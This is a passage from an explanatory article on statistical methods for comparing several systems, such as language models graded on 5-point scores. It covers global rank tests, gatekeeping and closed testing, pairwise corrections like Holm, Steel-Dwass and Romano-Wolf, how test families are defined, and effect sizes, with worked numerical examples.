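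Software output can also make the tests appear to disagree when they don't. The R package dunn.test prints one-sided p-values by default and rejects when they are at most 0.025, according to R Documentation's *dunn.test*. A printed value of 0.03 is therefore not significant at the 5% level, and corresponds to a two-sided 0.06. The rstatix function described in R Documentation's *Dunn's Test of Multiple Comparisons* prints two-sided values, as SPSS and GraphPad do. Anyone who mistakes a one-sided 0.03 for a two-sided value will think it disagrees with a Kruskal-Wallis p-value of 0.08, although neither result is significant at the 5% level.

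Unequal group sizes cause a subtler problem, because Kruskal-Wallis compares each system with a mixture that contains more of the larger groups. Sizes can easily become unequal, for instance when one system's answers often fail to parse or when a researcher adds a new system to an old set of scores. *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks* (Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues, 2018) shows that the test can miss or detect the same set of differences depending only on how the answers are divided among the groups. Its example is three dice that beat each other in a circle, each beating the next 7 times out of 12. With equal groups, all three have the same expected mean rank, so more data does not help the test detect the differences. With two thirds of the observations on one die, a quarter on another and a twelfth on the third, the expected mean ranks differ, and the test will almost always reject if the sample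 is large enough.

The circle of X, Y and Z behaves the same way. With 100 answers each, the global p-value is 0.80. With 145 answers from X, 10 from Y and 145 from Z, and the same score proportions within each group, H is 8.02 and p is 0.018. Y now contributes little to the mixture, so the test mostly compares Z with X, and Z wins that comparison 60% of the time.

Brunner and colleagues recommend replacing ranks with pseudo-ranks, which give every system the same weight in the mixture regardless of how many answers it has. Pseudo-ranks are identical to ordinary ranks when every system has the same number of answers, and the problem arises only with three or more systems. Pseudo-ranks still depend on which systems are in the comparison. Brunner and colleagues also reject ranking each pair separately because they say it would create new problems, one of which is probably the circle of X, Y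 and Z. They disagree with Benavoli and colleagues on this, partly because the two teams want different things. Joint ranking gives one consistent ordering of all the systems, while separate ranking gives a result for two systems that the others can't change. No method based on ranks offers both for every dataset.

### A significant global test with no significant pair

The opposite disagreement, a significant global test with no significant pair, occurs when the evidence is spread over many pairs. Suppose that A and B have one mean rank, C and D have another, and the Dunn z for each of the four pairs across the divide is 2.1. H is then half the sum of the four squares, 8.82, which gives p = 0.032, but the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value for each of those pairs is 0.21. Romano and colleagues give an example with two z values of 1.83. Their squares add up to 6.70, above the threshold of 5.99,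 but neither value reaches 1.96. With up to five equal groups, a significant Kruskal-Wallis result guarantees at least one Dunn z above 1.96 before correction. With six it does not, because if three systems have one mean rank and three have another, a z of 1.92 is enough for the global test to reject. Corrections are the most common reason for this pattern, according to the University of Geneva mailing, which also lists small or very unequal groups, pairwise tests that discard the other groups' data, and follow-up tests that leave out the comparison that produced the global result. A researcher who gets this result can report that the systems are not all alike and that the data do not show which ones differ.

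## First view: test pairs only after the global test rejects

Gatekeeping means running the pairwise tests only if the global test rejects. In the four-system example, Kruskal-Wallis gives p = 0.080, so we would not run any pairwise tests, including the one between A and D, which would give p = 0.010.

The argument for this rule is that unadjusted pairwise tests often produce a significant result when no systems differ. If four systems have the same score distribution, at least one of the six pairwise tests will be significant in about 20% of experiments. With eight systems and 28 pairs, the figure is about 51%. A researcher who looks at all the pairs and reports only the one that stands out has still run all of those tests. Gatekeeping requires a single global test at the 5% level first. When no systems differ, 95% of experiments stop there, so the researcher can report a false pairwise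 difference in at most 5% of experiments, however they test the pairs. A correction for multiple testing gives this guarantee only if the researcher counts the tests honestly.

### Fisher's rule in current use

Ronald Fisher proposed this rule in 1935: researchers run ordinary t tests on pairs of groups after a significant F test. The method is called the least significant difference, after the smallest gap between two groups that would be significant in an unadjusted test. A rank version for the four-system example uses Dunn's test, which has a standard error of 8.59 for every pair, so the least significant difference is 1.96 × 8.59 = 16.8 ranks. Only A and D, 22.2 ranks apart, differ by more than that.

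Ben Meuleman, the statistician who wrote the University of Geneva mailing, takes the strict position that researchers should neither run nor report follow-up tests if the global test is not significant. He makes an exception for comparisons that were explicit hypotheses from the start. Researchers may report these, but he advises them to describe the difference without drawing a statistical conclusion. He also defends global tests against statisticians who would skip them, mainly because complex designs allow many comparisons and a sequence of global tests is a practical way to limit them.

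Papers that evaluate language models often follow this rule. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, gave 164 coding problems to GPT-4o in five prompt formats. They ran Kruskal-Wallis on each outcome, and Mann-Whitney tests with a Bonferroni correction only where that test was significant. *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025) applies the same rule to human ratings of four ways of generating text, with a Friedman test followed by corrected Wilcoxon tests. *Behavioral Augmentation of UML Class Diagrams* (2025) defines Dunn's test as a procedure that follows a significant Kruskal-Wallis result, although Dunn's test doesn't require one.

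These researchers also correct the pairwise tests, which Fisher did not. In some of the papers, only the correction limits false positives, because every global test is significant. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models and a group of 100 people on 30 tasks, with one global test per task. All 30 were significant at p < 0.001, so gatekeeping excluded none of the 630 possible pairwise comparisons.

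Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, tested seven models on one set of synthetic coding tasks and two sets of real ones, one from before the models' training cutoffs and one from after. For every model, Kruskal-Wallis gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴, because pass rates were 44 to 61 percentage points higher on the synthetic tasks. Only the comparison between the two real sets was in doubt, and the global test could not limit false positives there, since the synthetic tasks made that test significant whether or not the real sets differed. After a correction across all 21 pairwise tests, this comparison was significant for one model, with a negligible effect size.

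### Why the rule works for three systems

We can use closed testing, a method from 1976, to see when gatekeeping controls the familywise error rate. One hypothesis implies another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "A, B and D all have the same score distribution" implies "A and D have the same score distribution". Closed testing rejects a hypothesis only if its own test and the tests of all hypotheses that imply it are significant at 5%, with no further adjustment for multiple comparisons.

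This works because combining all the true null hypotheses gives one statement that is also true and implies each of them. The procedure therefore can't reject any of them without also rejecting the joint statement, and a valid 5% test does that at most 5% of the time. Romano and colleagues point out that this argument holds however the tests depend on each other.

With three systems, the global null is the only other hypothesis that implies a given pairwise null, so closed testing reduces to a global test followed, if it rejects, by unadjusted pairwise tests. If the global null is false, at most one pairwise null can be true, because any two together would make all three systems the same. The test of that one null has a 5% error rate. The adjusted p-value for a pair is the larger of its own p-value and the global one.

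The four-system example becomes a case of this when the researcher leaves out C, whose counts are identical to B's. Kruskal-Wallis on A, B and D gives p = 0.035. The adjusted p-value for A against D is the larger of 0.010 and 0.035, so the difference is significant. The table shows how the global test changes as the researcher adds middling systems, each with B's counts, to the comparison of A with D.

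| Systems in the comparison | H | H needed at 5% | Global p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 6.65 | 3.84 | 0.010 |
| A, B, D | 6.73 | 5.99 | 0.035 |
| A, B, C, D | 6.77 | 7.81 | 0.080 |
| A, B, C, D and another copy of B | 6.79 | 9.49 | 0.15 |

H hardly changes as systems are added, but the threshold rises each time. A gatekeeper would therefore report a difference between A and D with three systems but not with four. A correction for the number of pairs also gets stricter with more systems, though more slowly here. The Bonferroni-adjusted p-values for the four rows are 0.010, 0.030, 0.059 and 0.099.

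### What gatekeeping costs

How many pairwise findings gatekeeping loses depends on the pairwise test that follows the global test. Goeman and Solari report that statistics handbooks usually recommend an F test followed by Tukey's honest significant difference. Tukey's method compares every pair with a threshold based on the largest gap that chance would produce among all the groups, and it controls the familywise error rate without the F test. Requiring a significant F test first can only remove pairwise findings, since a pair must then pass both tests. The only gain is the chance to reject the global null when no pair is significant.

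With three groups, the Tukey threshold is also unnecessary after a significant F test. Goeman and Solari simulated three groups of six with a standard deviation of 1 and compared unadjusted pairwise tests with Tukey's method, using each only after a significant F test. The unadjusted tests never found fewer differences. They found at least one more in about 26% of experiments when the true means were 0, 1 and 2, and in about 16% when two of the three means were equal.

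The simulations also compared four tests of the global null, including the F test, which combines all the pairwise gaps as Kruskal-Wallis does, and a test that uses only the largest gap. These two had almost the same power: 80% against 80% or 81% for means of 0, 1 and 2, and 90% against 89% or 90% when two means were equal. With three groups, requiring either test to reject first lost at least one pairwise finding in only 6% to 11% of experiments, compared with unadjusted pairwise testing and no global test.

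A third option is to name one pair in advance and use its test as the global test. With normally distributed data, this test had 90% power when the pair had the largest true difference, 37% when the difference was half as large, and 5% when the two groups were equal. The same reasoning applies to Kruskal-Wallis and Mann-Whitney, but the percentages will differ for 5-point scores.

### Why it fails for four

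With four systems, two pairwise nulls can be true while the global null is false. Suppose A and B have the same score distribution, C and D have another, and the two distributions are far apart. The global test will nearly always reject, and the researcher then tests A against B and C against D at 5% each. The Mann-Whitney tests for these pairs use separate answers, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Dunn's test produces fewer false positives here, but only because its standard error includes the distance between the two pairs and can be twice as large as it should be for A against B. For the same reason, it would miss real differences within each pair.

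Anthony Hayter showed in 1986 that Fisher's method is most likely to produce a false positive when all the groups but one are equal and the remaining group is far away. The outlier makes the global test significant, and the equal groups are then compared using unadjusted pairwise tests. In large samples, the familywise error rate in this case is 12% with four groups, 20% with five, 29% with six and 44% with eight. With eight groups, that is not much better than the 51% with no global test.

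This arrangement is common in model evaluation, where researchers often include an old or small model as a baseline. If the baseline is much worse than everything else, the global test is significant in every run and provides no evidence about the systems the researcher wants to compare. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) notes that researchers frequently report using Fisher's method even though its error control is adequate only for three groups. In Romano and colleagues' terms, Fisher's method gives weak control, which limits false positives only when all the null hypotheses are true, rather than strong control, which limits them whichever hypotheses are true.

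Closed testing still gives strong control with four systems, but it needs more tests. There are 14 hypotheses: six pairs, four sets of three, three statements of the type "A equals B and C equals D", and the global null. Five tests must be significant before the researcher can reject "A equals D". In the four-system example, their p-values are:

| Hypothesis | Test | p |
|---|---|---|
| All four are equal | Kruskal-Wallis | 0.080 |
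| A, B and D are equal | Kruskal-Wallis | 0.035 |
| A, C and D are equal | Kruskal-Wallis | 0.035 |
| A equals D and B equals C | Sum of two squared Mann-Whitney z values | 0.036 |
| A equals D | Mann-Whitney | 0.010 |

Four of the five are significant, but the global test is not, so the procedure does not reject.

*Multiple testing* (2026) describes a shorter alternative, the Tukey-Welsch procedure, which tests every subset of the groups but uses a stricter level for small subsets. For a subset of p groups out of k, the level is

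$$\alpha_p = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{p/k}$$

when p is at most k − 2, and the ordinary 5% for larger subsets. With four groups, each pair gets a level of 2.53%. In the case where A equals B and C equals D, the chance of at least one false positive is then exactly 5%. A pair still counts as significant only if every larger subset that contains it is significant too, so this procedure also stops at the global test in the four-system example.

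### A corrected pair is itself a global test

A pair that is significant after a valid correction is evidence of a difference, even if the global test is not significant. If a procedure limits the familywise error rate to 5% and no systems differ, it finds a significant pair in at most 5% of experiments. Rejecting the global null whenever any pair is significant after correction is therefore a valid 5% test of that null, which Romano and colleagues prove as a lemma in a few lines. So the usual reading, that a non-significant global test means there is no evidence of any difference and a significant pair must be a fluke, does not follow for pairs that are significant after a valid correction.

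In the version of the example where one of D's answers moves from 2 to 3, Kruskal-Wallis gives a p-value of 0.062, and the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value for A against D is 0.040. Both are p-values for the hypothesis that all four systems are the same. A gatekeeper who stops at 0.062 has chosen one of two valid tests of that hypothesis, and the other rejects it, so stopping there does not show that the data lack evidence against it.

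The original data already contain such a case. The Bonferroni correction allows for any relationship among the six tests, so it requires a z of 2.64. The tests overlap because each system appears in three of them, and a Tukey-style threshold that accounts for this is 2.57. The Mann-Whitney z for A against D is 2.58, which gives an adjusted p-value of about 0.049.

Closed testing also rejects "A equals D" if each step uses the largest z instead of Kruskal-Wallis. The z for A and D is 2.58, which exceeds the thresholds of 2.57 for all four systems, 2.34 for sets of three, 2.24 for the statement about two separate pairs, and 1.96 for the pair itself. The margin over 2.57 is tiny, and the thresholds are approximations for heavily tied scores, so the global p-value of 0.049 deserves little weight on its own. But it is hard to argue that the Kruskal-Wallis p-value of 0.080 settles whether the systems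 differ when an equally valid test of the same hypothesis gives 0.049.

Kruskal-Wallis also has a disadvantage for researchers who mainly care about pairs. A closed testing procedure is consonant if rejecting a joint hypothesis always leads to rejecting at least one of its parts. Using the largest pairwise z as the test statistic guarantees this, but using Kruskal-Wallis does not. *The Paradox of Poetic Intent in Back-Translation* (2025) reports a significant Friedman test for one translation metric, although Dunn's test found no distinguishable pair. The paper is inconsistent on this result, however, because it also lists that metric as the one without a significant Friedman test.

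When the global test rejects but no pair can be rejected, part of the 5% error allowance is used without producing a pairwise finding. Romano and colleagues show how to recover that part for two independent z values. If the joint test rejects only when at least one z also exceeds 1.96 in absolute value, the radius of its circular threshold can shrink from 2.448 to 2.421 while the error rate stays at 5%. This makes the procedure slightly more likely to reject each false hypothesis.

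They add that this improvement is unavailable when the joint hypothesis itself matters, and that a diffuse overall difference can be worth knowing about. Goeman and Solari make a similar distinction. The global null matters when the groups are levels of one thing, such as three doses of a drug, because any difference between them shows that it has an effect. When the groups are separate entities of equal interest, as four competing systems usually are, learning only that some of them differ is rarely enough. Kruskal-Wallis is therefore better suited to studies that compare levels of one thing.

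### Choosing the global test before seeing the data

Gatekeepers can reply that researchers must choose the global test before seeing the data. A researcher who plans to use Kruskal-Wallis, gets p = 0.080 and then switches to the largest z has run two tests and reported the one with the smaller p-value. If no systems differed, rejecting whenever either test rejects would give a false positive roughly 6% of the time. The increase is small because the two tests usually agree. But a researcher who is free to switch can also drop system C, which gives p = 0.035, or change the pairwise test, the ranking method or the correction, and each option raises the error rate.

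Goeman and Solari are equally firm on this point, and their example shows how much the choice can matter. They use the dried weights of 30 plants, ten grown under standard conditions and ten under each of two treatments. The unadjusted p-value for the difference between the two treatments is 0.004. Closed testing gives an adjusted p-value of 0.016 if the global test is the F test, 0.012 if it uses the largest gap, and 0.153 if it uses only the comparisons with the control group. Each of these three procedures is valid only if the researcher chose it without looking at the weights.

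The reply is correct that a researcher who committed to Kruskal-Wallis as the global test should accept its result and treat the difference between A and D as a lead for a new experiment. But the argument only supports fixing a procedure in advance, and it gives no reason to begin with Kruskal-Wallis. A researcher could also commit to the largest z, or to corrected pairwise tests with no separate global test. Few evaluation papers report when the sequence of tests was chosen, so readers often can't tell whether the global test was chosen in advance or used out of habit.

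If the researcher had named A against D as the one comparison of interest before grading any answers, its p-value of 0.010 would need no correction. The comparison would also be a valid test of the global null, because if all four systems are equal, A and D are equal. Meuleman advises treating a planned comparison as merely descriptive when the global test is not significant. That is stricter than error control requires, because the single planned test has a 5% false-positive rate whatever the Kruskal-Wallis result. His caution makes more sense when the plan lists several comparisons, or when the researcher's word is the only evidence of a plan.

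## Second view: skip the global test and correct the pairwise tests

A researcher who grades four systems usually wants to know which of them differ, and a significant Kruskal-Wallis test does not identify them. The second view is to skip that test, run all six pairwise tests, and adjust their p-values so that the chance of any false positive among them stays at or below 5%. That limit holds even without a preliminary test.

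### The case against a preliminary test

In East Carolina University's *Pairwise Comparisons*, the psychologist Karl Wuensch collected decades of arguments for skipping the global test. Thomas Ryan wrote in 1959 that the newer methods for multiple comparisons need no initial F test. Wilcox wrote in 1987 that with such procedures "there seems to be little reason for applying the F test at all". Howell wrote in a statistics textbook that the older advice to require a significant global test is wrong, and that following it makes the pairwise tests more conservative than their designers intended.

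In a 1996 review, Hancock and Klockars add that few research questions concern the global null. They also raise the two objections described under the first view: a preliminary F test limits false positives only when no groups differ, and it makes the largest difference pass two tests when one is enough.

Ryan thought the habit of running the global test first was left over from when Fisher's rule was the only method available, and it has lasted. The textbook section *Distribution-Free Two-Sided All-Treatments Multiple Comparisons Based on Pairwise Rankings* says that researchers would generally apply its corrected rank procedure after a significant Kruskal-Wallis test. *Multiple comparisons*, a Colorado State University course page, notes that instructors usually teach Tukey's test as the follow-up to a significant F test. In 2007 a journal reviewer asked a colleague of Wuensch's to add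 an analysis of variance to a paper because it was conventional, although the paper's pairwise procedure did not need one.

### Six corrections, step by step

The **Bonferroni** correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and caps the result at 1. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. Six tests at 0.05/6 each therefore produce a false positive at most 5% of the time, and less often when the tests overlap.

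**Holm's method** multiplies the smallest p-value by 6, the next smallest by 5, and so on, down to 1 for the largest. It then raises any adjusted value smaller than the one before it to match, and caps all values at 1. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applies the same rule to 27 tests, multiplying the i-th smallest p-value by 28 − i.

Holm's method is closed testing with a Bonferroni test at every step, and a short direct proof shows that it keeps the chance of rejecting any true null at or below 5%. Suppose three of the six nulls are true. Before Holm's method rejects its first true null, it can have rejected at most the three false ones, so the multiplier is still at least 3. An error therefore requires at least one of the three true nulls to have a p-value below 0.05/3, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same argument works for any number of true nulls and any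 correlation. Holm's method rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

**Shaffer.** Juliet Shaffer's 1986 method improves on Holm's by using the logical relations between the pairwise nulls. If A and D differ, B cannot be the same as both of them, and neither can C. Among four systems, the number of true pairwise nulls can only be 6, 3, 2, 1 or 0. Once the first null is rejected, at most three of the others can be true, so the multipliers are 6, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1. The method gives the same guarantee as Holm's, under any correlation. It requires that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. This holds for identical score distributions but not for the weaker null that neither system tends to win, since A can tend to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A.

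The **Steel-Dwass test** is the rank version of Tukey's test, according to *Nonparametric Multiple Comparisons* (2021), a help page for the statistics program JMP. According to SAS's manual, the test ranks the scores separately for each pair of systems, computes the Mann-Whitney z, and multiplies it by √2. It then compares the result with the studentized range distribution, which describes the gap between the largest and smallest of several independent standard normal values. For four systems, the 5% threshold is 3.63, which is the Tukey-style 2.57 from the first view multiplied by √2.

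The Steel-Dwass method is less conservative than Bonferroni because it accounts for the overlap between tests. It assumes that the groups are large enough for the normal approximation and that the systems' answers are independent, so it is unsuitable when all the systems answer the same questions. In a worked example from Washington University in St. Louis, five groups make ten pairs, six of which have uncorrected p-values below 0.05. The largest z is 2.79, and only two pairs exceed the large-sample Steel-Dwass threshold of 2.73 for five groups.

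**Romano-Wolf.** This 2005 method estimates the correlation between the tests from the data:

1. Compute a test statistic for every pair.
2. Draw a new sample of questions with replacement, keeping all the systems' scores on a question together. (If the systems answered different questions, resample each system's answers separately.)
3. Recompute the statistics, subtracting the observed differences so that the new values vary around zero, and record the largest absolute value.
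4. Repeat several thousand times. The adjusted p-value for the strongest pair is the share of resamples whose largest value is at least as big as the observed one.
5. Leave that pair out of the maximum and do the same for the next strongest, never letting an adjusted p-value fall below the previous one.

The method resamples whole questions, keeping each question's scores together, so it accounts for matched scores and correlated tests without a formula for either. It controls the familywise error rate only approximately, and this depends on the sample being large enough for resampled data to resemble new data.

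The **Benjamini-Hochberg** method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by 6/1, the second by 6/2, and so on. Working back from the largest, it then lowers any value that exceeds the next one to match it. This limits only the false discovery rate. The original proof covers independent tests, and later work extended it to a form of positive correlation. Pairwise comparisons do not clearly meet that condition, because a lucky run of scores for B can narrow its gap with one system while widening its gap with another. A stricter version covers any correlation by also multiplying each p-value by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6 = 2.45.

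The table gives the results for the four-system example, using the Mann-Whitney tests.

| Pair | Raw p | Bonferroni | Holm | Shaffer | Steel-Dwass | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.010 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| A and B, A and C | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| B and D, C and D | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| B and C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

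Holm, Shaffer and Benjamini-Hochberg give the same adjusted p-value as Bonferroni for A against D because they improve on Bonferroni only when several p-values are small, and this dataset has only one small p-value. Romano-Wolf should give a p-value close to that of Steel-Dwass, since both use the distribution of the largest difference. With 10,000 resamples, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002, so two runs could easily give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05.

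### One dataset on both sides of 0.05

The Steel-Dwass statistic for A against D is 2.58 × √2 = 3.65, just above the threshold of 3.633. JMP, unlike SAS, subtracts a small continuity correction, which lowers the statistic to 3.637. If the grader had given one of D's answers a 2 instead of a 3, the adjusted p-value would have been about 0.07.

So a researcher with these scores can report either that A and D differ significantly after correction or that no pair does, and can cite a respectable procedure for both. Trying both procedures and reporting the more favorable result does not raise the error rate above that of Steel-Dwass here, because Steel-Dwass finds every significant pair that Bonferroni finds. That error rate is 5% when no systems differ.

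Benjamini-Hochberg, by contrast, can reject when Steel-Dwass does not, for instance when several p-values are about 0.02, so a researcher who tries both gets more false positives. As with the global test, the remedy is to write down which correction will be used before grading starts. Steel-Dwass is a reasonable choice for independent answers and equal groups because its threshold for the largest difference is always a little lower than Bonferroni's, for example 3.03 against 3.12 with eight systems.

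### Evidence from graded answers and simulations

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, faced this choice at Bloomberg. They compared two systems that retrieve legal documents and summarise them in answer to a query. System B had better retrieval and a stronger summarising model. GPT-4o graded both systems' output for 117 real queries on scales of 1 to 4, taking the majority vote of ten runs per query. Two systems make one pair, so the multiple tests came from the quality dimensions.

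Pradhan and colleagues considered the Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections. They judged Bonferroni suitable for critical decisions with few comparisons, and chose Benjamini-Hochberg because their study was exploratory. After that correction, B was significantly better on completeness, correctness and relevance (p = 0.036 for relevance). A was better on readability (p = 0.020) and had fewer "extrinsic" hallucinations (p = 0.020).

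They did not report results for the other two corrections, but we can partly reconstruct them. A test's Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is at least its Benjamini-Hochberg-adjusted p-value multiplied by its rank, counting from the smallest p-value. Relevance ranks fourth at best, behind completeness, readability and hallucinations. If all the tests formed one family, the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value would be at least 4 × 0.036 = 0.14 for relevance and at least 0.06 for hallucinations. Two of the five significant findings, one favoring each system, therefore depend on the choice of correction.

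Arawjo compared corrections by simulation to choose the defaults for the evalstats toolkit. The scores ran from 1 to 5 and came from 13 distributions, including some that pile up at one end of the scale and some with two peaks. Arawjo simulated 500 datasets for each combination of settings, with 3 to 20 systems answering the same 15 to 1,000 items. Bonferroni, Holm, Shaffer and Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted the p-values of Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, while the other methods computed their own statistics. Power here means the share of datasets in which the truly best system differed significantly from every other system.

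| Correction | Familywise error, all sizes | Familywise error, 30 items | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.9% | 1.9% | 38.2% |
| Holm | 2.9% | 1.9% | 39.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.9% | 1.9% | 40.5% |
| Romano-Wolf | 4.3% | 3.6% | 40.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.8% | 4.8% | 40.6% |
| Friedman-Nemenyi | 0.6% | 0.5% | 31.9% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 3.2% | 2.2% | 44.4% |

Most of the familywise methods have similar power. The best of them finds the top system in about two more datasets out of a hundred than Bonferroni does. The exception is Friedman-Nemenyi, the test on average ranks that Benavoli and colleagues criticised, which has by far the lowest power. Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer become more conservative as systems are added, and their error rate falls from 3.9% with 3 systems to 2.0% with 20.

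Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer for fewer items or when a researcher needs to keep the p-values of a particular pairwise test. The two had the same average power on these 5-point scores, so the main reason to choose Romano-Wolf is that its error rate is closer to the intended 5%. Westfall-Young, a permutation method, was closer still but took about 40 times as long to run.

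The error rates come from datasets in which no systems differ, where the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate. The 3.2% for Benjamini-Hochberg therefore does not show that it limits familywise errors when some systems do differ. Its power is higher, but it controls only the false discovery rate, which is a weaker guarantee. The 5-point scores were also all synthetic, because Arawjo had trouble finding large benchmarks that use such scales.

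With enough data, the choice of correction hardly matters. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, had 18 models grade the same 6,081 answers to programming exercises as 0, 0.5 or 1. Of the 153 pairs of graders, 146 differed significantly, and they were the same 146 under both corrections tried, Holm and the closely related Holm-Šidák. The correction can decide the result when there are 30 answers per system, but with 6,000 nearly every difference is significant, and it is more useful to ask how large the difference is.

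### Which tests belong to one family

Every correction depends on how many tests are counted as one family, and no theorem determines that number. Wuensch asked why the family should be one experiment rather than every comparison in the paper, or everything a department tests in a decade. Another contributor in the same discussion jokingly proposed a "careerwise error rate", under which senior researchers would eventually have to stop testing. Ryan, who wanted corrections almost everywhere, conceded that the question has no easy answer.

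Many rubrics have several dimensions, so the question of what counts as a family comes up immediately. Four systems scored on five dimensions make 6 × 5 = 30 tests. If the family is all 30, Bonferroni raises the p-value for A against D from 0.010 to 0.30. If each dimension is its own family, the p-value is 0.059 as before, but each dimension then has its own 5% chance of a false positive. If no systems differ and the dimensions are independent, the chance of at least one false positive across the five is up to 23%.

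A workable rule is to include in the family every test that could have produced the claim. Suppose a paper's headline is that D beats A on accuracy. If the researcher chose accuracy as the main dimension beforehand, the family is the six accuracy tests, and the other dimensions are supporting detail. If the headline would have been whichever dimension showed a difference, the family is all 30 tests. As Ryan points out, a plan justifies a lighter correction only when it reduces the number of tests.

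One grader's scores on different dimensions often rise and fall together, and the corrections handle this very differently. In the extreme case, the grader gives each answer the same score on all five dimensions, so the six p-values of the example each appear five times. Bonferroni still gives 0.30 for A against D. Benjamini-Hochberg gives 0.059 because it multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, 30, and divides by the number of p-values at least that small, 5. Romano-Wolf still gives about 0.05 if the resampling keeps all of an answer's scores together, because the copies add no new chances of error. Real dimensions fall somewhere between this case and independence, which is a good reason to prefer resampling for a rubric with many dimensions.

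Researchers also disagree about whether to correct for comparisons that they ran but do not discuss. *evalci* (2026) uses its Python library to compare nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions. It highlights only the eight pairs of models that are next to each other in the ranking, but applies the Holm correction to all 36 pairs, on the grounds that unreported tests count too. Three of the eight differences are not significant after the correction, including the 1.3-percentage-point difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B (adjusted p = 0.065).

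*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* corrects within smaller families. The 27 comparisons between the decision model Jev Choice and the language-model judges form one family, and the 27 for a second model, Decider Choice, form another, so adding the second model did not change the first one's p-values. The paper labels another 34 tests as uncorrected. Of these, 21 compare the model Jev Score with language-model judges on ordinal scores. Jev Score was significantly more accurate in 7 and significantly less accurate in 2. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21 tests, so most of the nine are probably real, but the paper gives no way to tell which.

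### Whether corrections hide real differences

Corrected tests miss more real differences, which is the usual objection to them. Suppose the true gap between two systems is large enough that a single uncorrected test would detect it 80% of the time. With six pairs, Steel-Dwass detects it about 59% of the time and Bonferroni 57%. With 30 tests, Bonferroni detects it 37% of the time.

Cribbie (2003), in *Pairwise Multiple Comparisons*, questioned judging procedures by the familywise error rate, which ignores missed differences, and compared procedures that control it with procedures that don't on how likely they are to identify differences correctly. Ryan took the opposite view. He wrote that a missed effect loses the researcher a publication, but a false one wastes the time of other people who try to explain it, and that the effects a correction hides tend to be small.

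Which error is worse depends on the decision. A team screening 20 prompts to choose a few for further testing loses little from a false positive, because the next round will catch it. For pilot work like this, Hancock advised skipping the correction and making firm claims only from a new sample. A paper's claim that one system is better than another usually isn't retested, so a false positive there matters more.

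Researchers can also recover the lost power by collecting more data, which is often cheap with a model grader. To get back to 80% power with Bonferroni over six pairs, they need about 54% more answers per system, or 46 instead of 30. With 30 tests, they need about twice the original number. The extra answers must be to new questions, because regrading the same 30 answers adds much less information.

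### When one baseline is enough

Running fewer tests also makes the correction less strict. If a team only wants to know whether each new system differs from the current one, four systems need three tests instead of six. Steel's test for this design, which JMP describes as the rank version of Dunnett's test, requires a z of 2.35, compared with 2.57 for all pairs. Holm's method also works, and is safer when every system answers the same questions.

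In the four-system example, suppose A is the current system. Bonferroni or Holm correction over the three comparisons with A gives p = 0.030 for D and 0.28 or more for B and C. D differs significantly from A, although the Kruskal-Wallis p-value is 0.080. If B is the current system, none of the three comparisons is significant, and A is not tested against D.

The baseline must be chosen for a reason that does not come from the scores, for example that users already have it. A researcher who names A as the baseline after seeing that it has the lowest score has in effect searched all six pairs for the largest gap, and so needs the threshold of 2.57.

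## Third view: report the size of the differences, not a verdict

In the third view, the researcher reports how large each difference is, with an interval that shows how uncertain the estimate is. The researcher does not decide whether A and D differ, as in the first two views. Psychologists call this approach the "new statistics", according to Li (2015). Mangiafico's *How Should We Analyze Likert Item Data?* gives similar advice for survey items with ordered answers, saying that researchers should not rely on p-values alone to decide that an effect is meaningful.

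In the four-system example, the same 120 scores give a global p-value of 0.080 and a p-value for A against D of 0.010, 0.059 or 0.049, depending on the correction. A reader can't tell from any of these how much better D's scores are than A's. Moving one of D's answers from a 2 to a 3, and then a second, changed which tests were significant each time, but Cliff's delta, a measure of size defined below, only rose from 0.37 to 0.39 and then to 0.41.

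A p-value also depends on the amount of data, not just the size of a difference. If each system had 300 answers with the same proportion of each score, the global p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁴, but D's advantage over A would not change.

### Measures of size

**Cliff's delta** is the probability that a random answer from one system outscores a random answer from another, minus the reverse probability. It runs from −1 to 1. The 900 pairings behind the Mann-Whitney test already contain everything it needs:

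$$\delta = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{n_A n_D} = \frac{503 - 169}{900} = 0.37$$

Delta is the Mann-Whitney statistic on a different scale, δ = 2U/(n_A n_D) − 1, and U = 617 gives the same 0.37. Some researchers instead report U/(n_A n_D), the probability of superiority, which is 0.69 here. It is the chance that D's answer beats A's, with each tie counted as half a win. Kitchenham and Madeyski (2024) simulated small experiments in *Recommendations for analysing and meta-analysing small sample size* and found negligible bias in both measures. Tests based on the probability of superiority had equal or better power than tests based on delta.

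**Cohen's d** is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. A's mean score is 3.2 and D's is 3.9. The standard deviations are 1.06 and 0.88, which pool to 0.98, so d = 0.7/0.98 = 0.72.

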